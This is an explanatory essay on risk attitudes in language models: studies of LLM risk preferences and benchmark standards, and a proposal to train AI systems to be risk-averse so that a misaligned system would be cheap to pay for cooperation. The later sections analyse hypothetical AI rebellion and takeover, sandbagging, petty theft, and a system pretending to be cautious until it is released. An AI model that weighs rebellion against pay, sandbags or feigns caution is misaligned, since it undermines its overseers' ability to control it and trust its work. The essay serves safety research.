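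These results are compatible with those of Ge and colleagues, because none of the 12 older models was a reasoning model and so the study could not detect the effect that Ge and colleagues found. The two groups also define "human-like" differently. Bini and colleagues call a model human-like on a question if it makes the mistake that most people made in the original experiment. For Ge and colleagues, the model's choices must correlate with people's across many versions of a question. A model could pass the first test by remembering a famous experiment, since textbooks print the questions with the usual answers. Ge and colleagues changed the numbers in their gambles to make this less likely.

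### Cautious investors

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, found that every model they tested was cautious. In June 2026 they gave 12 models, ranging from a 2024 version of GPT-4o to Claude Sonnet 4.6, a series of choices between two investment portfolios. Each question stated the expected return and standard deviation of both portfolios. The models had to reply with a single letter, and none reasoned before answering.

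Buchanan and Foster scored a portfolio with expected return μ and standard deviation σ, both in percent, as

V = μ − β(μ² + σ²)

where a larger β means more caution and zero means that only the expected return matters. They estimated β for each model from hundreds of choices. It was positive for all 12 and ranged from 0.0031 for Qwen3 8B to 0.0114 for Ministral 3 8B.

Suppose one portfolio returns 8% on average with a standard deviation of 15%, and another returns 12% with a standard deviation of 30%. The scores are 7.1 and 8.8 for Qwen3 8B, so it favours the second portfolio, and 4.7 and 0.1 for Ministral 3 8B, so it favours the first. Two people who asked these models the same question could end up with very different savings.

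This caution is easier to interpret than the conversational models' choices in the study by Ge and colleagues. The questions state the expected returns, so a model that chooses the lower one isn't doing so because it miscalculated an average. It may still be repeating standard investment advice, since the prompt uses the words "annual financial portfolio". The same model might take more risk with a gamble that wasn't presented as an investment.

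The models all sensibly favoured a portfolio with a higher return and a lower risk, and they rarely preferred A to B, B to C and C to A. But when both portfolios were identical, GPT-4o chose one label over the other more than 99% of the time on average, and several other models favoured one label as strongly. Adding a third portfolio that was clearly worse than both originals also changed how strongly the models preferred one original to the other.

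Buchanan and Foster removed the effect of order by asking each question with the options in both orders and combining the results. This is a good way to estimate a model's underlying preference, but someone who asks for advice usually asks only once. If the model only slightly prefers one portfolio to another, the order in which she lists them may determine where she invests.

### The same attitude in different tasks

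A model that is cautious with investments could still take risks in other tasks. In *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2026) tested for a general risk attitude by giving six models and 100 people three unrelated tasks. Both groups steered a simulated drone through hidden winds, decided how urgently a patient needed treatment, and divided money between safe and volatile investments. The models included GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and each model completed every task 100 times.

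In each task the model rated the danger from 0 to 100, and the researchers placed its decision on a five-point scale from cautious to aggressive. They then estimated how aggressively it would act at each level of danger and averaged the estimates. They did this to distinguish a model that misjudges a risk from one that judges it correctly and takes it anyway.

Five of the six models ranked in the same order of boldness in all three tasks. The exception, Grok 4, was the most aggressive with the drone and the most cautious with patients and money. Sun and colleagues report perfect agreement only after leaving it out. The agreement still needs some explanation, although leaving out Grok 4 looks like choosing the data to suit the conclusion. Even if they had been free to drop any one model, the chance that the other five would rank in the same order in all three tasks by luck is at most about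 1 in 2,400.

The models' general attitude to risk could explain this, but so could the way they use the rating scale. Suppose two models take the same middle course through the same wind, and one rates the danger at 40 while the other rates it at 70. The second counts as bolder because it acted the same way despite reporting more danger. A model that habitually gives high ratings would look bold in every task. To rule this out, the researchers could compare the models' decisions in identical situations without using their ratings.

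Sun and colleagues also found that the models covered a much narrower range of risk attitudes than the people did, which they attribute to training that averages over many people's feedback. Their comparison is weak evidence for this explanation, because 100 people will usually cover a wider range than six models even if individual models differ from each other as much as individual people do.

This study tested a different kind of stability from the work that found conversational models unstable, so the results need not conflict. Sun and colleagues repeated situations in a fixed format and compared the models' rankings across tasks. Ge and colleagues, like Buchanan and Foster, changed details that should not matter, such as the order of the options. A model can answer consistently each time a question is repeated but change its answer when the question is reworded.

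### Moving a model towards a person's attitude

The simplest way to get an assistant to adopt its user's attitude to risk is to instruct it to. When Bini and colleagues told their models to think like a rational investor who uses expected utility, rational answers to preference questions rose by 4.3%. Telling the models to think like an ordinary retail investor lowered rational answers by 3.9%.

More detailed instructions did not help. A four-step guide to calculating expected utility had no useful effect on answers to three questions based on prospect theory. A summary of the human biases that the theory describes, with a warning to avoid them, reduced the models' rational answers by about 29% and increased their human-like answers by about 20%. Describing a bias apparently made these models more likely to show it, although models trained since 2024 may handle such warnings better.

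Dubedy (2026), in *Persona-Conditioned Risk Behavior in Large Language Models*, reports a far larger effect. GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, played a simulated slot machine in the role of a rich, middle-income or poor person, and could stop at any time within 50 rounds. It played an average of 1.1 rounds as the rich person, 7.8 as the middle-income person and 37.4 as the poor person.

Dubedy argues that GPT-4.1 reproduced prospect theory's predictions without being instructed to. But the prompt told the rich character to "avoid unnecessary risk" and the poor one to "take calculated risks". The simplest explanation is that the model roughly followed these instructions. A better test would give both characters the same goal or swap their goals.

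The experiment shows that a short description can change a model's behaviour a great deal, but not that the change is the right size. One of the machines paid double the stake with a probability of 35%, so players lost an average of 30 cents per dollar staked. A user who says that she is willing to take calculated risks probably doesn't want an assistant to play it for dozens of rounds. Her income is an even worse guide to how much risk she wants to take, because many people with little money are careful with it.

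Training gives finer control. Buchanan and Foster set two target values of β, 0.0001 and 0.0045, and trained a separate copy of Llama 3.1 8B to choose according to each. The original model's β was about 0.009. On portfolios outside the training data, the copies had values of 0.000087 and 0.00456. They claim that both targets fall within the 95% confidence intervals, but by their own standard errors, both fall just outside. The misses are small in practice, at about 13% and 1%. In the example with returns of 8% and 12%, the original model favours the steadier portfolio, while both trained copies favour the riskier one.

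Training also almost eliminated the preference for one label over another when the portfolios were identical. The effect of adding a worse third option shrank in the nearly risk-neutral copy but grew in the more cautious one.

This is the most successful of the three attempts, but the task was easier than matching a real person. The researchers picked the targets themselves, so they knew exactly what the model should do. A real client's answers would give only a rough estimate of her β, and the estimate might be different a week later. The training and the test also used the same type of question. Before relying on such a model, a developer should measure a client's attitude, train on some of her choices, and check the model against her later choices about something other than portfolios.

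### What counts as a correct answer?

All of these studies need a standard to measure models against. One of Ge and colleagues' questions, paired here with a new one, shows how much the choice of standard matters. The first question offers $3,500 for certain or an 80% chance of $5,000. The second divides both probabilities by four, offering a 25% chance of $3,500 or a 20% chance of $5,000.

| Standard | First choice | Second choice |
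|---|---|---|
| Highest average payoff | 80% chance of $5,000 | 20% chance of $5,000 |
| Typical human choice, as prospect theory predicts it | $3,500 for certain | 20% chance of $5,000 |
| Consistency with the independence axiom | Either | The same prize as in the first choice |
| A particular user's attitude | Whatever she would choose | Whatever she would choose |

Ge and colleagues call their payoff maximiser rational, and by that standard taking the certain $3,500 is a mistake. But expected utility theory allows that choice if, for example, utility is the square root of the payoff, which gives the certain sum a utility of 59.2 and the gamble an expected utility of 56.6. Someone with this utility function would choose option B in all three pairs with gains, differing from the maximiser on two of them. Buchak's theory permits the certain sum even for a person who values every dollar equally.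 A benchmark that marks this choice wrong therefore tests for risk neutrality about money, which is a much stricter standard than rationality under either theory.

Matching people is a reasonable goal for a researcher who wants a model to predict human behavior. As a standard for advice, it would reward a model for taking the certain $3,500 and then the 20% chance of $5,000, a pair of choices that violates independence. It also leaves open which people the model should match. If 70 people in 100 take the certain sum, a model can match the majority by always taking it or match the group's proportions by taking it 70% of the time, but neither policy would suit the 30 who prefer the gamble.

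Consistency is the least demanding standard, and testing it takes more than one answer. It cannot be the only standard, because a model that always took the riskier option could be consistent and still give terrible advice. It is also not neutral, because anyone who thinks the Allais preferences are reasonable will reject a test based on the independence axiom.

Bini and colleagues make a further assumption in scoring one of their questions, that a rational agent plays safe. The question uses Kahneman and Tversky's pair of choices, in which the same final sums appear first as gains and then as losses. They count playing safe both times as rational, playing safe with gains but gambling with losses as human-like, and gambling both times as neither. But a person who gambles both times treats the same final sums in the same way, and expected utility theory allows her to like risk. The safe option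 and the gamble also have the same expected payoff, so an agent that maximises expected payoff, which Ge and colleagues call rational, could gamble both times and fail this test.

An assistant built to follow its users' risk preferences might score badly on all of these benchmarks while doing its job well. It should take the $3,500 for a cautious client and the gamble for a bold one, which looks inconsistent to anyone who doesn't know whom it is choosing for. A fair test would describe a real person in each question and compare the assistant's answer with the choice that person made after understanding the odds.

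## A proposal to make AI systems risk-averse for safety

In *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), a paper for the research organisation Forethought, the philosophers Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill propose that AI companies train systems to be cautious about their own money and computing power, because a cautious system would be much cheaper to bargain with if the rest of its training went wrong. They choose this attitude to risk for its effects, rather than taking it from the person the system serves, and they do not claim that people have it or that rationality demands it.

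### Why a risk-neutral system is too expensive to pay

Suppose a company tries to build a system that follows instructions, but the system ends up wanting to make paperclips. If the company would shut it down on finding out, the system has little to lose by trying to escape human control. Thornley and MacAskill suggest that the company pay the system for its work and, after some vetting, let it spend the money as it likes. The system would then forfeit its pay if it rebelled and failed.

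A system that is risk-neutral about resources would demand too much in return for cooperating. Suppose it thinks that a rebellion has a 50% chance of winning it all the resources in the universe and will otherwise leave it with nothing. If it is certain that the company will pay, it will cooperate only for more than half the universe. If it thinks the chance of payment is 51%, it will want more than 98%. It would value even a rebellion with a 1% chance of success as much as 1% of the universe. No company could afford or credibly promise that much, and a system that received it could use it to seize the rest.

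### What a cautious system would accept

The attitude that Thornley and MacAskill recommend is constant absolute risk aversion, or CARA. A system with this attitude has the utility function

u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw)

where w is its wealth in dollars, including the present value of its future pay, and α measures its caution. Utility is 0 when the system has nothing and approaches 1, but never reaches it, as wealth grows. If α is 0.01, then $100 has a utility of 0.63 and $400 has a utility of 0.98, so the rest of the universe can add only 0.02 more. This system would take $40 for certain over an even chance of $100 or nothing, which is worth about $38 to it.

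Now suppose again that a rebellion has a 50% chance of success, and that the system sees a 51% chance of receiving a promised payment of x dollars. Failure and a broken promise both leave it with nothing. Its expected utilities are

Rebelling: 0.50 × 1 = 0.50

Cooperating: 0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x))

Cooperating is better if e^(−0.01x) is less than 1/51, which means x must be more than 100 × ln 51, or about $393.18. Thornley and MacAskill's figure of $394 is therefore enough. If the system discounts future money at 10% a year, a wage of about 10 cents a day is worth as much to it as $394 now.

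If p is the chance that a rebellion succeeds and q is the chance of payment, the payment must exceed

(1/α) × ln[q / (q − p)]

and no payment is enough unless q is greater than p. The table gives the break-even payment for several pairs of beliefs and two levels of caution.

| Chance that rebellion succeeds | Chance of payment | α = 0.01 | α = 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51% | $393 | $3.93 million |
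| 50% | 90% | $81 | $811,000 |
| 90% | 95% | $294 | $2.94 million |
| 99% | 99.9% | $471 | $4.71 million |
| 60% | 51% | No payment is enough | No payment is enough |

Dividing α by 10,000 multiplies every payment by 10,000. The less cautious system is almost risk-neutral about ordinary sums, since it values an even chance of $2,001 or nothing at almost exactly $1,000. It would still choose a 51% chance of $3.94 million, equivalent to about $1,000 a day, over a 50% chance of the universe. Thornley and MacAskill expect a day's work from a superintelligent system to be worth far more than that. If they are right, a developer could miss the intended level of caution by a factor of thousands and still afford the system's cooperation.

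### Why this kind of risk aversion?

The proposal stays within expected utility theory. A CARA system obeys the independence axiom, so it never has the Allais preferences. It is risk-averse only because money has decreasing marginal utility for it.

Other kinds of risk aversion would do much less to lower the price. In the example with chances of 50% and 51%, four systems with no other wealth would demand these payments:

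| Attitude to resources | Payment needed |
|---|---|
| Risk-neutral | 98% of the universe |
| Buchak's theory, with r(p) = p² and every unit equally valuable | 96% of the universe |
| Expected utility, with the square root of resources as utility | 96% of the universe |
| CARA, with α = 0.01 | $393 |

Buchak's risk function reduces the weights of both chances, to 25% and 26%, but does not change the value of the universe. The CARA system is cheap because a few hundred dollars brings its utility close to its upper limit.

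The square root has constant relative risk aversion, which means that a richer agent is as willing as a poorer one to risk a given fraction of her wealth. Some such curves also have an upper limit, so the table alone does not rule them out. But all of them make an agent more willing to risk a fixed sum as she grows richer, as the square root did in the first section. A system with such a curve might therefore become more willing to take risks of a given size as its pay accumulated.

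Under CARA, existing wealth does not affect choices. Because e^(−α(w + x)) equals e^(−αw) × e^(−αx), wealth multiplies the exponential term for every option by the same amount and cancels out of the comparison. Independent background risks cancel in the same way. Among risk-averse attitudes, only CARA has this property, which also helps with training because the trainer can tell which choice is correct without knowing what the system owns or expects to earn. By contrast, Thoma and Weisberg showed that background uncertainty could reverse the choices of an agent who followed Buchak's theory.

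CARA's other advantage concerns repeated bets. Many risk-averse agents who refuse a single favourable bet would accept a hundred of them, as Samuelson's colleague did. A system running as many copies of itself might therefore reason that the copies would do better overall if they all acted as if they were risk-neutral. Samuelson's proof rules this out for a CARA agent, whose response to a bet never depends on its wealth. With α at 0.01, the agent would refuse even 100 of Samuelson's coin tosses, although the series is almost certain to make money.

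Few people would think that sensible. The same system would not risk more than about $69 for an even chance of an unlimited fortune. Rabin treated such consequences as absurd, but here they are the reason for choosing the curve. Thornley and MacAskill say that CARA is a bad model of human preferences and that "AIs' risk attitudes need not seem sensible to us". Their recommendation depends on the premise that developers should give a system whatever risk attitude makes it safest if its goals turn out wrong, as long as it remains useful.

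### Can such a system do useful work?

An AI system that would not risk $70 for a chance at a fortune could still work as a fund manager, because its caution applies to its own resources, and its employer can pay it in a way that makes it willing to take risks with other people's. Hedge funds do something similar with traders, who are usually cautious about their own wealth.

For example, suppose a fund's yearly profit will be between $0 and $1 million. The owner could promise the system a $400 bonus with a probability equal to the profit divided by $1 million. A profit of $500,000 would give the system a 50% chance of the bonus. Its expected utility would rise linearly with the expected profit, so it would invest as a risk-neutral manager does.

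Another possible objection is that a system would stop trying once it had a few hundred dollars. Thornley and MacAskill reply that a utility curve represents only preferences between gambles, not how hard an agent will work for another dollar. They are right under the formal interpretation of utility. But the curve then doesn't guarantee effort either, so developers would have to train the system to work equally hard at every level of wealth, as Thornley and MacAskill suggest.

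Payment could also discourage sandbagging (deliberately doing a task badly). Suppose that proving a result in safety research would lower the system's chance of a successful rebellion from 50% to 49%. With a 51% chance of payment, a risk-neutral system would require almost 2% of the universe to do the work properly, but the more cautious CARA system would do it for $1.99.

That works when humans can check the proof. But they often can't tell whether a plan for making AI safe is any good, and a system that gets paid for plausible work has no reason to do better. Risk aversion lowers the price of good work but doesn't help humans recognise it. Thornley and MacAskill suggest audits, criticism from a second AI system, and payment years later, when humans may be able to judge the work. With a five-year delay, the $394 rises to about $633. Delayed payment rewards honest work only if people eventually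 find out whether the work was good and the system expects them to.

### Near-certain success, petty theft and broken promises

Under the formula, no payment is enough for a system that is surer of winning than of getting paid. Thornley and MacAskill accept that this limit applies to extremely powerful systems. They hope that weaker ones, including the same systems earlier in training, will reveal their unintended goals in return for payment and help to make later systems safe. The proposal therefore secures cooperation only for a period, and its value depends on what people achieve in that time.

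A reader of Forethought's newsletter worried that making AI systems risk-averse would remove "warning shots", the failed rebellions that might alert people to the danger, and leave only attempts that succeed. The reply was that a system that revealed its misalignment in exchange for payment would provide a similar warning without the damage. Such a confession would probably alarm people less than a real attempt to seize power, but a safety plan that relies on failed attempts has to accept the chance that one succeeds.

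Too much caution causes a different problem. Suppose the system can cooperate for a 51% chance of $394 or steal $10 with a 99% chance of getting away with it. With α at 0.01 it cooperates, but with α above about 0.07 it steals, because $10 already gives it most of the utility it can get. This sets an upper limit on how cautious a system should be. Even at 0.01, the system would steal if it could take $71 instead of $10. Offering more than $394 would hardly change that, because the utility of $394 is already near the maximum. If the chance of payment were raised to 95%, the system would steal only if it could take about $283 or more.

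Whether an AI system trusts its developer to pay therefore matters more than how much the developer offers. AI systems have some reasons for distrust, since developers control almost everything a system sees, and both developers and users are likely to make fake offers. A system may also doubt that anyone will honour a promise after AI has transformed society. Thornley and MacAskill recommend real payments from the start, public commitments, communication channels that never carry false offers and perhaps a charitable trust with a legal duty to pay. Because the sums are small, developers can build a long record of paying them. Small sums also protect against rival bidders, since a system that thinks it has a 51% chance of getting $394 from its developer will refuse a 50% chance of the universe from someone else.

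However, CARA utility has no lower limit, which causes trouble if the system cares about disasters. In one of Thornley and MacAskill's examples, a system likes blue paperclips and hates red ones. It turns down a near-certainty of any number of blue paperclips to avoid a 1 in 100 million chance of 2,000 red ones, because the red ones have a utility of about −485 million. A system with similar preferences about human suffering might disobey any instruction that slightly raised the risk of a terrible future, or even try to wipe out humanity to prevent one. Paying the system would reduce the problem, because it could spend the money on making a disaster less bad, but would not remove it. Thornley and MacAskill therefore advise against combining CARA with the goal of maximising welfare.

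### Training the attitude

The simplest methods are to describe risk aversion in the written principles a company uses in training, or to train a model on cautious answers to hypothetical choices. Thornley and MacAskill also propose offering systems lotteries with real prizes, rewarding choices that fit the intended utility curve and letting the systems spend what they win.

Their most ambitious idea, payment-augmented reinforcement learning, adds payments to ordinary training. Each payment raises the system's utility, on the intended curve, by a fixed multiple β of the reward it has just earned. Leaving out discounting, a system that has already earned A dollars and now receives a reward of r gets

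(1/α) × ln[1 / (1 − β × r × e^(αA))]

With α at 0.01, β at 0.5 and no earlier earnings, a reward of 1 pays $69.31 and a reward of 0.5 pays $28.77. A strategy that always earns a reward of 0.5 has the same average reward as one that is equally likely to earn 1 or nothing, so training favours neither. A system that maximised its average payment would prefer the second strategy, which pays $34.66 on average, while a system with the intended curve would be indifferent. Training therefore pushes towards the intended attitude to money whenever it pushes towards higher rewards. The method has no effect if only two total rewards are possible, since every attitude to risk then favours the higher one.

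This method does not make the system care about money, though. A system that cared only about completing its tasks, or only about its reward, would behave the same way in training but ignore the payments. A system with ambitious goals might also pretend to be cautious until its developers released it. Thornley and MacAskill think such pretence is less likely than with other training targets, because caution about resources is simple and models may learn it before they can scheme. They cite an experiment in which GPT-4o learned to make cautious choices from 32 examples. This supports the claim that models can learn caution quickly, but not the claim that the caution would survive in a system with a real chance of seizing power.

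Other researchers use "risk-averse" training for a different purpose. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes methods that make a model cautious about its training reward, for example by improving its average result in the worst cases, to prevent rare harmful answers. A model could become very reliable at avoiding such answers and still gamble with its own money.

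### From small stakes to enormous ones

Developers can afford to train systems only on small gambles and cannot safely offer them a real chance to take over the world, so risk aversion learned from small gambles has to carry over to much larger ones. Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, tested this by training Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on low-stakes choices and then giving it hypothetical choices with prizes up to 98 orders of magnitude larger. Before training, it chose the safe option, called "Cooperate", 2.45% of the time. This rose to about 65% after training on worked answers, 67% when some training questions had two or more equally good options, and 46% after training on pairs of better and worse answers. They found similar effects in four other models.

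A rise from 2% to about two-thirds shows that the attitude can generalise. It is not a reassuring rate for a safety measure, since the model still chose the long shot in about a third of cases. The test also contains no rebellion. In one of its medium-stakes questions, the model has $70,000 in the bank and must choose between two gambles:

| Option | Chance of gaining | Chance of losing $70,000 | Average result |
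|---|---|---|---|
| "Cooperate" | 86% chance of $28,000 | 14% | $14,280 |
| Risk-neutral choice | 78% chance of $890,000 | 22% | $678,800 |

A CARA system with α = 0.01 picks the first option, giving up more than $660,000 on average to lower its chance of ruin from 22% to 14%. A model can learn to answer such questions without becoming less likely to deceive its developers.

In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tried to teach models risk aversion as part of their character. They wrote first-person statements such as "I am risk-averse, not timid" and trained each model to respond the way a copy of it did when given those statements in its prompt. The training situations were open-ended and excluded the test's format, two-option questions with stated probabilities, so that a model could not simply learn that format. They used two Qwen models and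 two of Google's Gemma models.

The researchers then changed the format, for instance by replacing numbers with words such as "likely" or making the model act through a software tool. On these tests, the best character-trained versions of the two Qwen models made the intended choice 90% and 95% of the time, compared with 46% to 57% for versions trained directly on gambles. On the Gemma models, direct training did as well or better. The researchers compared twelve sets of statements, so the results for the best one probably overstate what a developer would get on the first attempt.

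General knowledge scores barely changed, but two side effects matter for the proposal. The largest Gemma model became too cautious on every question close to the point of indifference, the kind of error that could lead to petty theft. All four models also developed a stronger preference for immediate rewards. Short-sighted systems may be less interested in taking over the world, but they would also care less about a payment five years away, and Thornley and MacAskill hope to use such payments to get honest safety research.

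Thornley co-authored both experiments, and no independent group has yet repeated them. The models tested are also far smaller than the systems the proposal is meant for.

### Would the system reason its way out?

Thornley and MacAskill think a sophisticated system would have little reason to change its preferences, though it might notice that it prefers a 51% chance of $394 to a 50% chance of the universe and decide that this is foolish. Unlike Bob's preferences under Buchak's theory, its preferences satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory, so nobody can exploit them through a series of trades. The usual arguments about repeated choices and many copies do not apply either. Real systems can only approximate the curve, as with any utility function.

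This shows that a CARA system's preferences are coherent, which removes one motive for changing them, but not that training would produce a system whose deeper goals support those preferences. Suppose the system values every paperclip equally and can always turn one dollar into one paperclip. Rationally, it should be risk-neutral about dollars, so its trained caution about money works against its goal. Thornley and MacAskill conjecture that training would change the goal, because a system that was irrational or badly mistaken about money would do poorly elsewhere in training. If they are wrong, reflection could remove the caution in the systems that most need it.

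### How much depends on human caution?

Thornley and MacAskill appeal to human behaviour, saying that risk aversion in resources is plausibly a large part of why people rarely try to take over the world. They offer no evidence for this, and there are many other explanations. Most people have almost no chance of success, would face prison or death if they failed, and think that seizing power is wrong. Measuring how much risk aversion contributes would require comparing people with similar opportunities and scruples but different attitudes to risk.

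The evidence on human risk attitudes gives the claim mixed support. People generally prefer a salary to a gamble with the same average payoff. But they often pay more than the average return for a small chance of a large gain, as Tversky and Kahneman's students did and as buyers of lottery tickets do. If human caution prevents coups, it is not because people consistently avoid long shots. People also tend to accept larger gambles as they become richer, a pattern that CARA avoids.

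The proposal depends very little on the claim. The $393 follows from the utility function and the two probabilities, and would be the same if people were reckless and only the police prevented coups. A second comparison, that people can do useful work for employers whose goals they do not share, is better supported, but Thornley and MacAskill use it only as an initial reason to think that cautious systems could be useful. The human examples make it more believable that a real agent with messy preferences will settle for a modest income. They cannot show that a machine will, because employees also have consciences, friends and a fear of punishment, all of which a misaligned system might lack.
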